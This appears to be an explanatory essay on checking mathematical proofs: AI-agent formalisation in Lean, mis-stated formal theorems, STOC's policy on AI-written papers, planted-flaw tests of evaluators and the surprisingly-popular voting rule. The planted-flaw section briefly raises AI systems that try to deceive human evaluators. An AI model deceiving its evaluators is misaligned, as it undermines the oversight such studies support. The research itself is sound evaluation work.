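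Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite this proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. It exposed many errors in the published articles, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. The team also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

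The most serious error was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

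Experts were therefore right to believe the classification but wrong to accept one of the arguments for it. The theorem and its proof call for very different levels of confidence. If each of 500 articles independently had a 99% chance of containing no serious error, the chance that all of them were sound would be 0.7%. Even at 99.9%, it would be only 61%. A well-calibrated expert would have expected the proof to contain serious errors, but could still have been confident in the theorem if mathematicians could usually repair such errors.

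Experts had already repaired one large gap in the proof. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part about a class called quasithin groups was not. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Experts also had evidence that did not depend on any single article, since nobody had found a simple group missing from the list in the decades after the announcement.

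The Lean proof cannot show whether the experts were well calibrated, because a single true theorem is consistent with 80% confidence as well as 99.9%. It also does not show that long proofs usually reach true conclusions. People tend to formalise theorems they already believe, and they cannot complete a formal proof of a false one, so a list of completed formalisations is as selective as the employer's record of the people it hired.

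Feedback this late also does little to improve anyone's judgement. Forty years passed before anyone found the flaw in the 1986 proof, so the original reviewers could not learn from it before reading their next paper. If formal checking in Lean exposed an error within weeks, reviewers could compare it with the confidence they had stated and learn which kinds of argument they tend to trust too much.

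### What a formal check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people still have to check that it is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless programmer might write the theorem for Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement would then be false, because a, b and c could all be zero. Lean would accept it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

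A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

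The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete, and Lean would have rejected any proof that it was complete. But if a definition had let in extra groups, the list would still be complete, and Lean could accept the proof.

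Formal checking therefore still requires human judgement, but it leaves far less to judge. An expert can read 5,600 lines, but not 43.1 million. Other people also need to be able to run the check. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

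### Asking authors to explain their proofs

Most new papers still depend on human reviewers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how a leading conference in theoretical computer science plans to handle AI-written work in 2027. The organisers say that AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. They expect that these authors could not explain their results well or answer questions about them.

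Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors must record a 20 to 30 minute video about their work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

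A good explanation is the kind of indirect evidence that Goldman described. Authors who understand a proof are more likely to have noticed an error in it, and a reviewer can judge their understanding faster than they can check the proof. But this evidence can mislead. The specialists who wrote the classification surely understood their work and still made mistakes, while an author may be unable to explain a correct proof found by an AI. Rejecting that proof would be a mistake if only correctness mattered, but the organisers also want talks that other researchers can learn from.

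The limit of five does not seem to have prevented a large increase in submissions. The conference received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600. STOC lists 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members. There might have been more without the limit. The organisers call the rules experiments, and authors will not learn the committee's decisions until February 2027.

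### Planting flaws to test evaluators

Evaluators can get faster feedback if someone mixes solutions with known flaws into their work. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five collections of solutions for this purpose. For some, they had an AI insert an error into a correct solution and then checked the result. Science experts rewrote many of the flawed solutions to make the errors subtler, and test cases confirmed the bugs in programs. In other collections, specialists marked mistakes an AI had made on its own.

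In the medical collection, a single clinician typically recognised 92% of the correct AI answers but only 44% of the flawed ones, even though clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. A clinician was thus about 5.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. By the formula for when an evaluator adds accuracy, the clinician's judgments would improve on a source only if it is right less than about 85% of the time.

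Clinicians did even worse at saying what was wrong, naming the same problem as the expert annotation in 34% of the flawed answers tested. An evaluator who rejects a bad solution for the wrong reason may accept the next bad one. Programmers judging whether code worked were right 98% of the time, probably because they could look for a test it failed.

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real flaws evaluators have missed. Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in a set of proofs, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers caught 60% of each, so there were about 15 real flaws and 6 remain. But if real flaws are half as likely to be found, there were about 30, and 21 remain. Twenty planted flaws are also too few for a precise estimate, since finding 12 of them is consistent with a true detection rate of about 39% to 78%.

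The estimate depends mostly on whether the planted flaws resemble real ones. Recchia and colleagues warn that their planted flaws may differ from the errors of an AI that is trying to deceive people. Reviewers who practise on planted flaws might learn to recognise the habits of the person who planted them instead of how to find errors.

### Comparing votes with predictions

Another way to judge answers without an answer key is to ask people what they expect others to say. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

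For example, suppose many reviewers judge a proof that is equally likely to be sound or to have a subtle gap. If it is sound, 90% of them will call it sound. If it has a gap, 65% will miss it and call the proof sound. The reviewers know these rates but not which kind of proof they have. Those who call it sound should put the chance that it is sound at 58%, and predict that about 80% of reviewers will agree with them. Those who think they have found a gap should put the chance that it is sound at 22%, and predict that about 71% of reviewers will call it sound.

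| | Proof has a gap | Proof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who call it sound | 65% | 90% |
| Average prediction of that share | 76% | 79% |
| Majority's verdict | Sound | Sound |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Gap | Sound |

The rule gives the right verdict in both cases, while the majority misses the gap. It works because the predicted vote falls between the votes expected under the two possibilities, so the true answer gets more votes than predicted. Even with three reviewers, the rule would be right about 73% of the time in this example, compared with 63% for a majority vote.

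Prelec and his co-authors tested the rule on questions with known answers, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The same idea can be used to score individuals without an answer key. In 2004, Prelec proposed rewarding people whose answers prove more common than the group predicted.

The rule can fail if people misjudge what others know. Suppose the reviewers who find the gap think it is obvious, and predict that only 30% will call the proof sound. The average prediction falls to 62%, below the actual 65%, so the rule selects "sound". It can also select a mistaken minority's answer. If 10% of reviewers report a gap that does not exist, and everyone else expects almost no one to do so, "gap" will be surprisingly popular. Reviewers who know the rule could deliberately produce the same result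 by giving false predictions.

Even honest and accurate predictions cannot reveal an error if no reviewer has noticed anything wrong. If reviewers in 1986 had been just as likely to approve the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem whether or not it was flawed, their votes and predictions would have given no evidence of the error.
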